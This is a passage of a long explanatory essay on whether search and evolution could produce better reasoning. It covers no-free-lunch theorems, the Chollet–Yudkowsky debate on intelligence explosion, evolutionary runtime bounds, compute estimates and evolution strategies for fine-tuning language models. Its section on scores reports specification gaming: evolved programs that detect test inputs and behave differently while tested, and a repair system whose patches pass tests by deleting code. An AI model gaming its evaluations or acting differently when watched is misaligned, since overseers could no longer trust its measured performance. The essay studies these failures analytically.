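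This count alone doesn't settle much, because it treats every set of functions as equally likely to matter, and the sets that people work on might happen to be closed. Igel and Toussaint therefore add a better argument based on neighbourhoods. If a best candidate is never next to a worst one in some field, the set of functions in that field can't be closed, because some rearrangement of the values would put the two side by side. A limit on the number of local optima also rules out closure if it is below the largest number that rearranging the values could produce.

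The set of tour problems isn't closed under permutation either. The 190 driving times between 20 locations determine the total times of about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. If someone shuffled the tour times among the tours, almost certainly no table of driving times could produce the result.

When a set isn't closed, at least two methods differ on at least one measure of success. But the difference could be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show which method is better, so Igel and Toussaint promise only a "free appetizer".

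Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, extended the result to functions that aren't equally likely. All methods perform equally well on average exactly when functions that are rearrangements of one another have the same probability. Suppose exactly one of three candidates is the winner, with a 50% chance that it is A, 30% that it is B and 20% that it is C. Trying them in the order A, B, C takes 1.7 evaluations on average, while the reverse order takes 2.3. Someone who knows that the chances differ, but not which candidate has which chance, can expect to need 2, just as if the chances were equal.

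Wolpert and Macready make this point about real problems too. They accept that no practitioner faces an equal mixture of all functions, but argue that structure helps only if someone knows what it is and chooses a method to suit it. If P(f) is the probability of meeting function f, then the probability of finding the values y is

P(y | m, a) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, a) · P(f).

A method does well if it finds good values on the functions that are likely to come up. Wolpert and Macready think that years of research on the travelling salesman problem produced methods that match the tours researchers care about, even though P(f) for those tours is very hard to write down. The lists of nearby cities that made annealing much faster are an example of such a match.

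### Continuous spaces and self-play

The theorem also has exceptions that don't depend on knowledge of a particular field. One is in continuous spaces, where a candidate can be any point on a line. Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2017), in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, show that under mild technical conditions, all methods are equal only if every function that can come up is practically flat, which leaves nothing to search for. Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009), in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, had objected that an earlier result of this kind exposed a weakness of probability theory on infinite spaces. They proved a version of the theorem that uses only rearrangements and holds for spaces of any size. The dispute matters little in practice, because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and so work with finite spaces.

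The other exception is self-play, in which a program trains a champion by playing games against itself. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready judge a champion by its payoff against an opponent who always picks the most damaging reply. Suppose a program has tried every reply to one move, and the lowest payoff was 5. It then finds a reply to a second move that gives a payoff of 3. The second move's worst case can't be better than 3, so the program can skip the remaining replies to it. Averaged over all possible games, a method that skips them does better than one that keeps testing them.

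The original theorem requires success to depend only on the values found. It doesn't apply here because the champion's worst case can depend on replies that the program never tested. The advantage comes only from skipping evaluations that could not have changed the choice of move. It doesn't extend to typical competition between species, where there is no champion to select. Wolpert and Macready show that in that case all search methods again perform equally well on average.

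### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the theorem in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quotes and answers the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Chollet's argument goes roughly like this:

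1. No problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems.
2. There is therefore no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence with respect to specific problems.
3. Experience confirms this. Octopuses are specialised in being octopuses, humans in being human, and Go programs in playing Go.
4. Nobody can therefore make a mind arbitrarily intelligent in isolation from its situation, as the idea of an intelligence explosion requires.

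The first step is true if all possible problems count equally. Yudkowsky objects to the second because the real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. It has regularities, and a system can be general by being good at finding many kinds of them.

Yudkowsky's main example is predicting coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

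(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

For example, after 150 heads and 75 tails, this is about two-thirds. Within a few hundred flips, the rule does almost as well on the 73% coin as the specialised rule, and can also adapt to a 7% coin.

Learning from earlier results can help a prediction rule far more than it hurts. If 1,000 coin flips give 730 heads, Laplace's rule assigns that exact sequence a probability about 10⁴⁶ times as high as a rule that always predicts 50–50. If they give 500 heads, Laplace's rule assigns the sequence about one twenty-fifth of the 50–50 rule's probability. The 50–50 rule would be the best possible if all sequences were equally likely, but it would still predict 50–50 after a thousand heads in a row.

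People are more general than Laplace's rule because they can also spot patterns such as heads, tails, tails, repeated. Solomonoff induction is more general still. It is an ideal method that considers every sequence a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It can learn any pattern a short program generates, although no real computer can run it. Yudkowsky thinks it makes sense to call each of these methods more general than the one before, because it does well in a wider range of the environments the real world is likely to produce.

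Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning when he compares species. Humans are specialised in some sense, but they have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not. The Moon was not part of the environment humans evolved in, but electrons behave there as they do on Earth, so people could use what they had already learned.

This is a convincing answer to Chollet's use of the theorem. If the argument worked, it would also show that humans are no better than octopuses at problem-solving in general, which is true only in a sense that has no practical interest. *superintelligence is a free lunch* points out that humans would score poorly on a test of all possible problems because most of them are tasks like finding two pixels of the same colour on a television screen. Nobody needs a machine to be good at all possible problems. The theorem also gives no reason to think that humans are near the limit on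 the problems they care about, so it can't rule out an intelligence explosion.

But Yudkowsky's reply does not show that a much more general reasoner can be built, because Solomonoff induction is a useful standard of generality rather than a design. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* sets the theorems aside for much the same reason as Yudkowsky, because an intelligence only has to do well in most environments, but it raises the possibility that even this is very hard. Chollet's other evidence has to be judged separately. For example, Chollet cites children who grew up without human company and never developed normal human abilities. Yudkowsky answers that evolution could rely on children having other people around, so their need for company doesn't show that a designed mind would share it.

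### Simplicity and the source of assumptions

If the real world has regularities, a method might do well on most real problems by assuming something very broad about them. In a paper on what the no-free-lunch theorem means for machine learning, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue that real data share a bias towards simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Hardly any possible data are simple by this measure, because there are so few short programs. Fewer than one in 10²⁹ files of a given length can be shortened by even 100 bits. Ordinary text files usually shrink much more than that, so they don't resemble random draws.

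However, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley, quoted on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, found that all search methods can be equal even on a set of functions that is easy to describe. For example, each of the lock's functions takes only a few words to describe, such as "4071 opens it and nothing else does", but if all combinations are equally likely, a failed attempt gives no clue about which of the others is right. Streeter showed in *Two Broad Classes of Functions* (2003) that the methods are no longer equal if simpler functions are more likely. If people tend to choose simple combinations, for instance, a thief can do better by starting with 0000 and 1234.

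The claim that the world itself is simple is also open to some doubt. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that this claim doesn't explain much, partly because what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the world. Some of the simplicity in datasets may come from the people who made them. For instance, if photographers usually put the animal in the middle of the picture, a program can learn to look there.

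Even if the world is regular, a given search method may not exploit the right regularities. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about science. Natural laws give scientific problems a structure, so some ways of searching for theories are better than others, but that is no reason to think scientists have so far used one of the better ones.

A system can learn its assumptions, for example by choosing the search procedure that does best on sample towns, but this works only if future towns resemble the samples, which is another assumption. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that any procedure for choosing assumptions relies on assumptions of its own. It compares this to David Hume's 1748 argument that past experience can't justify the belief that the future will resemble the past, because any such justification would already rely on that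 belief.

Wolpert and Macready proved a related result about choosing between search methods. Suppose a planner runs two methods on the same problem for a while and then continues with whichever has found the better solution. For any objective function, this is no better than continuing with the worse one when averaged over all possible pairs of methods. The average includes absurd methods that no one would use, so the result is no reason to ignore a good track record, but relying on one means assuming something about the methods as well as the problem.

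*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes that learning requires a basic assumption that neither experience nor evolution can teach. Neither can justify the assumption, since past success cannot prove that the same approach will keep working. But a system can have a useful assumption without justifying it. Natural selection favoured brains whose expectations suited past environments, and those brains still work because the world has stayed similar enough.

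The theorem therefore does not rule out the evolutionary route, but a search can beat chance only if its assumptions suit its problems. People can build these assumptions into the representation, the allowed changes and the objective, and a language model adds others learned from human writing and code. A search that starts from random programs and simple mutations has few useful assumptions about reasoning, so it would have to acquire most of them by evaluating candidate programs.

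## How many trials would the search need?

A search that starts with few useful assumptions has to learn nearly everything from its evaluations, so whether it is practical depends heavily on how many it needs. Mathematicians have proved how many evaluations very simple evolutionary algorithms need on artificial problems. We have only rough estimates for evolving something that can reason, mostly based on how much computing animal brains have done.

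### Four ways to score the same string

The simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, keeps one string of n bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy's fitness is equal or higher. It flips one bit per step on average but sometimes flips several at once, which random-mutation hill climbing never does.

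Suppose fitness is the number of 1s, a problem called OneMax. When i bits are still wrong, the chance of correcting one of them and changing nothing else is at least i/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. The algorithm therefore waits at most e·n/i evaluations on average for its next improvement. Adding up these waits from i = n down to i = 1 gives

e·n·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n),

or roughly e·n·ln n. For 100 bits this is about 1,250 evaluations. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves a lower bound with the same leading term, so for long strings no algorithm that relies only on this kind of mutation can do much better.

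The best string is all 1s in the next three problems too, but they give less reward for partial progress:

| What earns a higher score | Evaluations for 100 bits | Evaluations for 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every extra 1 (OneMax) | 1,250 | 2,900 |
| Only 1s that come before the first 0 (LeadingOnes) | 8,600 | 34,000 |
| Every extra 1 until five 0s are left, then only changing all five at once (Jump) | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10¹¹ |
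| Nothing except the best string | about 10³⁰ | about 10⁶⁰ |

For the first three, *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) gives growth rates of n·ln n, n² and nᵏ, where k is the number of bits that must change together.

In the Jump problem with 100 bits, fitness rises until the string has 95 1s. Strings with 96 to 99 score worse, so the algorithm rejects them. It has to flip the five remaining 0s in a single step and leave the other 95 bits alone. The formula for this chance in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) is

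(1/n)ᵏ · (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which comes to about one in 26 billion. At a millisecond per evaluation, OneMax takes just over a second and Jump takes about ten months.

Some of those trials are due to the algorithm's inefficiency. Someone who knew that exactly five bits were wrong could try every set of five in only about 75 million trials. A larger population doesn't help if the algorithm uses only mutation, because the number of trials still grows at least as fast as nᵏ. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports that crossover can do better, but that the best result for a standard algorithm with natural settings lowers the exponent by only one.

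In the last problem, as with the lock that only opens or stays shut, no order of trying the strings is better than any other. Even a search that never repeats a string needs about 6 × 10²⁹ evaluations on average, which would take 20 trillion years at a billion evaluations per second.

All four problems have the same search space of 2¹⁰⁰ strings, so its size is a poor guide to how many trials a search needs. The number depends on whether the score rewards partial progress. This also limits the benefit of faster computers, although Yampolskiy thought that a lack of computing power was the main reason nobody evolves software. Doubling the computer's speed nearly doubles the length of string that a OneMax search can handle in a given time, but adds only one bit in the last problem.

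Nobody knows which row of the table a search for better reasoning would resemble. Minsky's mesas and the 20-line 2-opt routine suggest that program search with random edits is often closer to the bottom of the table. In the 100-bit Jump problem, each additional bit that has to change at once multiplies the number of trials by about 100. A language model that writes the whole routine at once combines many such changes into a single edit.

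### What a search can learn from scores alone

In 2007, Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, first presented a more general theory about which behaviours evolution can acquire in a reasonable time, whatever its mutation rules. He published the journal version in 2009.

In Valiant's model, an organism's behaviour is a function r that outputs +1 (yes) or −1 (no) for each situation x. An ideal function f gives the best response. The organism's performance is the average of r(x)·f(x) over the situations it meets, so perfect behaviour scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. Mutation produces variants of r, and selection chooses among them using only estimates of their performance. A class of functions is evolvable if some set of mutation rules can get arbitrarily close to any ideal function in the class while the number of generations, the population size and the number of trials grow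 at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class is evolvable if and only if a learner can learn it efficiently from correlational statistical queries, according to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020). In such a query, the learner proposes a function φ and receives the average of φ(x)·f(x), accurate to within some tolerance τ. One direction of the proof is simple, because measuring an organism's performance is a query of this kind. For the other direction, Feldman showed how to build mutation rules that carry out a learner's queries one after another.

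Those mutation rules are rather artificial. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) points out that they exploit a selection rule that tolerates small losses in performance. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) shows, however, that the equivalence still holds when such losses are strictly limited. The theorem therefore describes what evolution could achieve with very well-designed mutations, and ordinary random mutations may achieve much less.

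Conjunctions, which require several particular bits all to be 1, are evolvable when all inputs are equally likely. Suppose there are three bits and the right rule is "bits 1 and 2 are both 1". The rule "bit 3 is 1" gives the right answer for four of the eight possible inputs. Changing it to "bits 1 and 3 are both 1" raises this to six, and replacing bit 3 with bit 2 raises it to eight. Each change improves the score, as in OneMax.

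Parity functions are not evolvable. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden set are 1. If the hidden set is bits 1 and 2, a guess of bits 1 and 3 is right for exactly half the inputs, and so is every other wrong guess. With 100 bits, a guess that includes 49 of 50 hidden bits scores no better than one that includes none.

Cleverer queries don't help much, because a query φ can correlate at τ or above with at most 1/τ² parity functions. With a tolerance of τ = 0.01, each query can test for at most 10,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, so covering them all takes about 10²⁶ queries.

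Yet parity is easy for a learner that sees individual inputs with their correct answers. Each example gives one equation about the hidden set, and a little over 100 examples are usually enough to solve for it. The average score omits this information. Language models get similarly detailed information when a prompt includes error messages and the result of each test instead of a total, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

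Evolvability can also depend on which inputs come up. Feldman proved that decision lists, which are simple chains of "if this, answer that" rules, aren't evolvable by a method that has to work for every distribution of inputs. These results show that there are some simple skills a search can't evolve if it receives only an overall mark. They don't show that reasoning can't evolve, and human brains are evidence that it can.

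### Limits that do not depend on conjectures

Many claims in computer science that a problem is hard rely on unproved conjectures. An important one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables can be made true, when each of its clauses contains three of them. The hypothesis said that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps.

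OpenAI's AI refuted this with a new algorithm and a computer-checked proof. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to

n·log log n / √(log n),

which eventually falls below c·n for any positive c. It has no practical effect on search, however. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm simply checks every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. It also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best exact algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

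The larger question, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

The limits on black-box search follow from counting and do not depend on either conjecture. Suppose only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting 100 variables makes a formula true. A solver that reads the clauses can rule out many settings at once, and if P equals NP it might find the answer quickly. A black-box search can only test whether each setting works, so even the best one needs about 6 × 10²⁹ attempts on average, as in the last row of the table.

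But the same reasoning shows that these limits are easy to avoid. They no longer apply once the search receives information beyond a score, such as the formula itself, the source code of a failing program or the slope of the objective.

### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Evolution on Earth gives some idea of how many trials a successful search might need. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever existed. Even the upper figure is tiny compared with the number of possible genomes. A genome of about three billion letters, the length of the human one, could take around 10^(1,800,000,000) forms. Selection must therefore have built on a great deal of partial progress.

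A computer would also have to test each creature, and Shulman and Bostrom expect this to take most of the computing power. They count neurons rather than animals, because a useful test of intelligence probably has to simulate a brain as it develops and learns. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

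The number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second depends on how detailed the model is. A simple model takes about 1,000, a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and more detailed models take thousands of times as many as that. Models that treat groups of neurons together could need only a few operations per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a computer would need a speed of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of activity in 10²⁵ neurons within one year. Bostrom used the same range in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

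The lower figure seems to be a slip, because their own inputs give about 10³⁴. The range is also measured in operations per second. A computer running at 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second for the whole year would perform between about 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines for the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the total directly. Ahuja and Schmidt explain in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that her estimate covers the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each doing about 10⁴ operations per second, as many as a nematode worm. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives a median of about 10⁴¹ operations, close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

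Both estimates leave out the animals' bodies and surroundings. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that a simulation would have to include a complex environment, which could increase the computation required by many orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom think a simple, specially designed environment might teach abstract reasoning better than a copy of nature would. They could not say whether avoiding evolution's waste would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. Cotra treated her estimate as an upper limit on the computation general intelligence would need. That is correct only if a single Earth's worth of evolution is normally enough to produce it, which is hard to establish because of observer selection.

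The largest known training run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing. Cotra's median of 10⁴¹ is 200 trillion times as large. The strongest models of late 2026 may have used several times as much as Grok 4, but that barely changes the comparison. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach 10⁴¹ operations after about 20 more years, though spending on computers is unlikely to keep up for that long.

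Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the largest data centre's monthly capacity to more than double by the end of 2026. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as researchers commonly estimate, 40 GPT-4-scale runs a month come to nearly 10²⁷ operations. At that rate, the data centre would need about 10 trillion years to reach Cotra's figure.

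These comparisons count against copying evolution but not against AI in general. The OpenAI model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis must have used far less than 10⁴¹ operations, because no existing data centre could do a trillionth of that in a year. It needed so much less because its developers trained it on human writing by gradient descent instead of starting from nothing.

### Why gradient descent needs fewer evaluations

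An evaluation returns one number, however many parameters a model has. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating slopes in a neural network, finds the slope for every parameter in the time of a few evaluations. Measuring the same slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take about 7 billion evaluations for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the search would have to repeat them at every step.

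Evolution strategies can estimate the slopes from far fewer scores by changing all the parameters at once. The basic evolution strategy keeps the best candidates as parents. The version for neural networks instead combines all of them:

g ≈ (1/(Nσ)) · Σ R(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ.

Here θ is the list of parameters and R is the reward, or score on the task. Each εᵢ is a list of random draws from a normal distribution, one for each parameter. N is the number of candidates and σ sets the size of the changes.

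This estimates the gradient g because candidates that moved in a good direction get more weight. If R is nearly linear close to θ, a candidate's reward is about R(θ) + σ·(g·ε). When we multiply this by ε and average over many candidates, the first term disappears because the random directions cancel out, and the second leaves σ·g. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any reward, the average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of R. The smoothed version has a slope even when R jumps, as it does when a marker counts each answer as right or wrong.

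Researchers expected the method to fail on large models because random directions only cancel completely over a very large number of candidates. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, compare the useful part of an update, along the gradient, with the random part at right angles to it. With d parameters, and a reward that changes in a straight line, the random part is longer by a factor of about

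√((d − 1)/N).

For 7 billion parameters and 30 candidates, this is about 15,000. Making the two parts equal would take about 7 billion candidates per step, as many as it would take to measure each slope separately. Earlier researchers had used populations in the thousands for networks with at most a few million parameters. One theoretical analysis suggested that the work needed to explore a model's parameters grows with the square of their number.

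### Small populations that work

This expectation turned out to be wrong, at least for models that have already been trained. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 candidates per step to fine-tune all the parameters of seven language models. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can use 100, 50, 6 and 3 to make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

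They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning. These methods sample various answers from one model and make the better answers more likely, whereas an evolution strategy varies the model itself. All the methods marked the same total number of answers. These are the percentages of puzzles solved for four of the models:

| Model and number of parameters | Before | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per group | Evolution strategy |
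|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy did best on the Countdown puzzle for all seven models, using the same settings each time, even though Qiu and colleagues had tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model. This is a clear win, but Countdown is a narrow test of reasoning.

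Sarkar and colleagues greatly reduced the memory and time needed to train with large populations. Storing a full set of random changes for every candidate takes too much memory, so they build each change to a table of parameters from two short lists of numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, this replaces nearly 17 million random numbers with 8,192. Training ran about 100 times faster at large population sizes. With the same hardware and time, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% on Countdown, against 23% with GRPO. A model with 14 billion parameters improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, after 12 hours on 32 processors.

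Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved models with even smaller populations, using only two candidates per step. The usual method rescales the rewards so that each group has the same average and spread. With two candidates, this always turns the rewards into +1 and −1, so a difference of one answer counts as much as a difference of a hundred. Training got worse with this rescaling but improved when it was removed. Cho and Han show that some earlier failures came from how researchers handled the reward rather than from population size, though they do not claim that two candidates are always enough.

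### Progress when every candidate is worse

Dailey and colleagues found that these searches often improve a model even though every candidate tested is worse than the starting model. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 steps, using 15,000 candidates, each tested on 800 puzzles. Partway through, almost no candidate beat its parent any more, but the parent kept improving.

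Each candidate moves a little way along the gradient, forwards or backwards, and much further in random directions that mostly do harm. The rewards still show which candidates were less bad, and the update uses them to weight all 30. This keeps the average forward movement but cancels much of the random movement. With the Sudoku experiment's settings, the random part of the update is about one-eleventh as long as the random part of a candidate. If harm grows with the square of the distance, the random part of the update does less than 1% as much harm.

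Two further tests support this explanation. When Dailey and colleagues moved the parent the usual distance but only toward the best of the 30 candidates, it improved more slowly. Making the changes small enough that some candidates beat the parent also worked less well, because the differences between candidates were too small to distinguish from noise.

These results are weaker evidence for the evolutionary route than the name "evolution strategies" suggests. Hill climbing, genetic algorithms and natural selection all need some offspring that are at least as good as their parents. This method can work without such offspring because it is closer to a very noisy form of gradient descent.

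### Why the starting point matters

All the language models in these fine-tuning experiments had already learned from large amounts of text through gradient descent. That training rewards partial progress because it scores the model's prediction of every word. An untrained model and its slightly altered copies would all get every Countdown puzzle wrong, so every reward would be zero and the search would have no more guidance than in the last row of the first table. A little initial skill can be enough, though, since the smallest Qwen model solved only one puzzle in 1,000 before fine-tuning.

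Training may also leave relatively few directions that matter for a new task. Qiu and colleagues suggest this may be why 30 candidates are enough, citing earlier evidence that fine-tuning needs far fewer dimensions than a model has parameters. If they are right, the search is much easier than one would expect from the number of parameters.

Fine-tuning can degrade abilities a model already had. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites a January 2026 paper by Abdi and colleagues reporting that evolution strategies lead to "catastrophic forgetting" in language models. So a higher score on one puzzle does not show that a model has become better at reasoning in general.

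A small population can sometimes work without a trained starting point. Dailey and colleagues also trained a network with 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, starting from random values and using only 16 candidates per step. But that network is tiny, and partial success on the task earns plenty of credit.

Learning language from scratch took much more computation. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small six-layer model to predict text one character at a time. A population of two did far worse than larger ones, and the best result came with 1,048,576 candidates per step. That run ended with a slightly lower prediction error than a similar-sized model trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of text per step, but took about 180 times as many processor-hours.

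## Is there a score that measures better reasoning?

A search improves whatever its objective function measures. Driving time covers nearly everything the delivery planner cares about, but nobody has a formula for the ability to reason. The best anyone can do is give an agent a sample of tasks and count how many it gets right.

An agent's score on a sample of tasks depends partly on how well it reasons, partly on peculiarities of those tasks and partly on luck. Selection favours a high score whatever the cause, so a search that compares hundreds of candidates is much more likely than a person comparing three or four to pick one that scored well because of luck or the choice of tasks.

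### High scores without the intended skill

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl. Their fitness was their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The search instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to get further. To prevent this, Sims let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

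*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such stories from researchers who had been surprised by evolution. In one, neural networks had to learn by trial and error which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored almost everything about the objects and never learned to recognise either kind. The program always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by treating each object as the opposite of the last one.

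Another case shows that behaviour in a test may not match behaviour elsewhere. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant separately and removed any that was faster than its parent, but copying rates eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

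People submitted these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often scores go wrong. GenProg, a system that repairs software by genetic programming, provides better evidence because its developers tried it on a fixed set of 105 bugs. Each candidate is a list of edits that delete statements or copy in others from the same program. Its fitness is the number of tests the edited program passes, with double weight for tests that expose the bug. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg fixed 55 of the bugs, at an average computing cost of $7.32 per fix.

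Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked those repairs:

| Result | Bugs out of 105 |
|---|---|
| GenProg's developers reported a fix | 55 |
| At least one repair gives the right output on every test | 18 |
| At least one repair is correct | 2 |

Most of the reported fixes gave wrong outputs but still passed, because some tests checked only that the program finished without signalling an error. Of the 110 fixes that did give the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Deleting a feature can be enough to pass the tests if only the failing test uses it. Some of these deletions also created security holes.

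To test how much the search had contributed, Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, a repair program that can only remove functionality. Its patches passed the tests for 27 bugs and correctly repaired three, slightly better than GenProg. Some of the team also worked on rival repair systems, but they published test cases that expose the faulty repairs, so others can check their findings.

When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed GenProg's bad repairs and ran it again, it found no repairs. They suggest that its search space may contain few correct ones. The score also gave the search little guidance, because most of the bugs made only one test fail. A candidate that had partly repaired such a bug scored no better than the original program, so the search was on one of Minsky's mesas. A more accurate score can stop a search from accepting bad candidates without helping it find good ones. Prophet,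 which learned from successful human repairs which candidates to try first, correctly repaired 14 of the same bugs.

### When progress lowers the score

A score can rank the best solution highest and still lead a search away from it. Suppose a robot in a maze scores higher the closer it finishes to the goal. A robot that stops in a dead end next to the goal then scores higher than one that gets halfway along the correct route, which may lead away from the goal at first.

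Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who came up with the example of IQ tests for bacteria, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two such mazes. In some runs they rewarded closeness to the goal. In others they ignored the goal and rewarded novelty, which they measured as

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ).

Here x is the place where a robot finishes, and the μᵢ are the k nearest finishing places of other robots, including those in an archive of earlier discoveries. A robot scores well if it ends up somewhere that few others have reached. Once the archive contains the dead ends, reaching them again earns little. For comparison, Lehman and Stanley also ran the search with random selection:

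| What selection rewarded | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the harder maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random. Rewarding novelty was also faster in the easier maze, needing about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for rewarding closeness.

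Novelty search still depends on people to decide which differences count. It worked here because the outer walls limited where robots could finish. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of those walls, robots could score as novel by wandering off into empty space, and the search solved the maze in only five of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in two. Reasoning is probably more like the open maze, because there are endless new ways to be wrong.

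A half-developed reasoner can fall into the same trap as the robot. On a test with four options per question, an agent that guesses gets 25% right. Suppose another agent works through each question in 20 steps, gets each step right 90% of the time, and fails if it makes any mistake. It gets only about 12% of the questions right, so selection discards it and keeps the guesser. If its accuracy per step rose to 98%, it would get about 67% right. A test that gave credit for correct steps would favour the second agent from the start, but someone would have to know which steps deserve credit.

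### Selecting for luck

Luck alone can make a search appear to succeed. Suppose it produces 100 agents that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and scores each on 90 independent answers. The standard deviation of a score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 90) ≈ 0.053,

or 5.3 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 63% and looks 13 points better than it is, although the search has achieved nothing.

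The table shows how much the best agent's score exaggerates its accuracy, in percentage points, when all the agents are really at 50%:

| Agents compared | 90 answers each | 900 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 100 | 13 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 5 |

The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of agents and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so a longer search increases it unless the scoring also becomes more precise.

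Noise also hides real improvements. If one of the 100 agents has a true accuracy of 55% and the rest are at 50%, the better agent gets the top score only about one time in 13 when each agent gives 90 answers, and about two times in three when each gives 900. An evolutionary search makes such choices repeatedly, so it can lose a good change soon after finding it and then build for many generations on one that scored well by chance.

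Asking an agent 90 different questions is more informative than asking it the same 30 three times. Repeating a question shows whether the agent's answer was a fluke, but only new questions can show whether the agent just happens to suit the original 30.

### Two tests on reasoning

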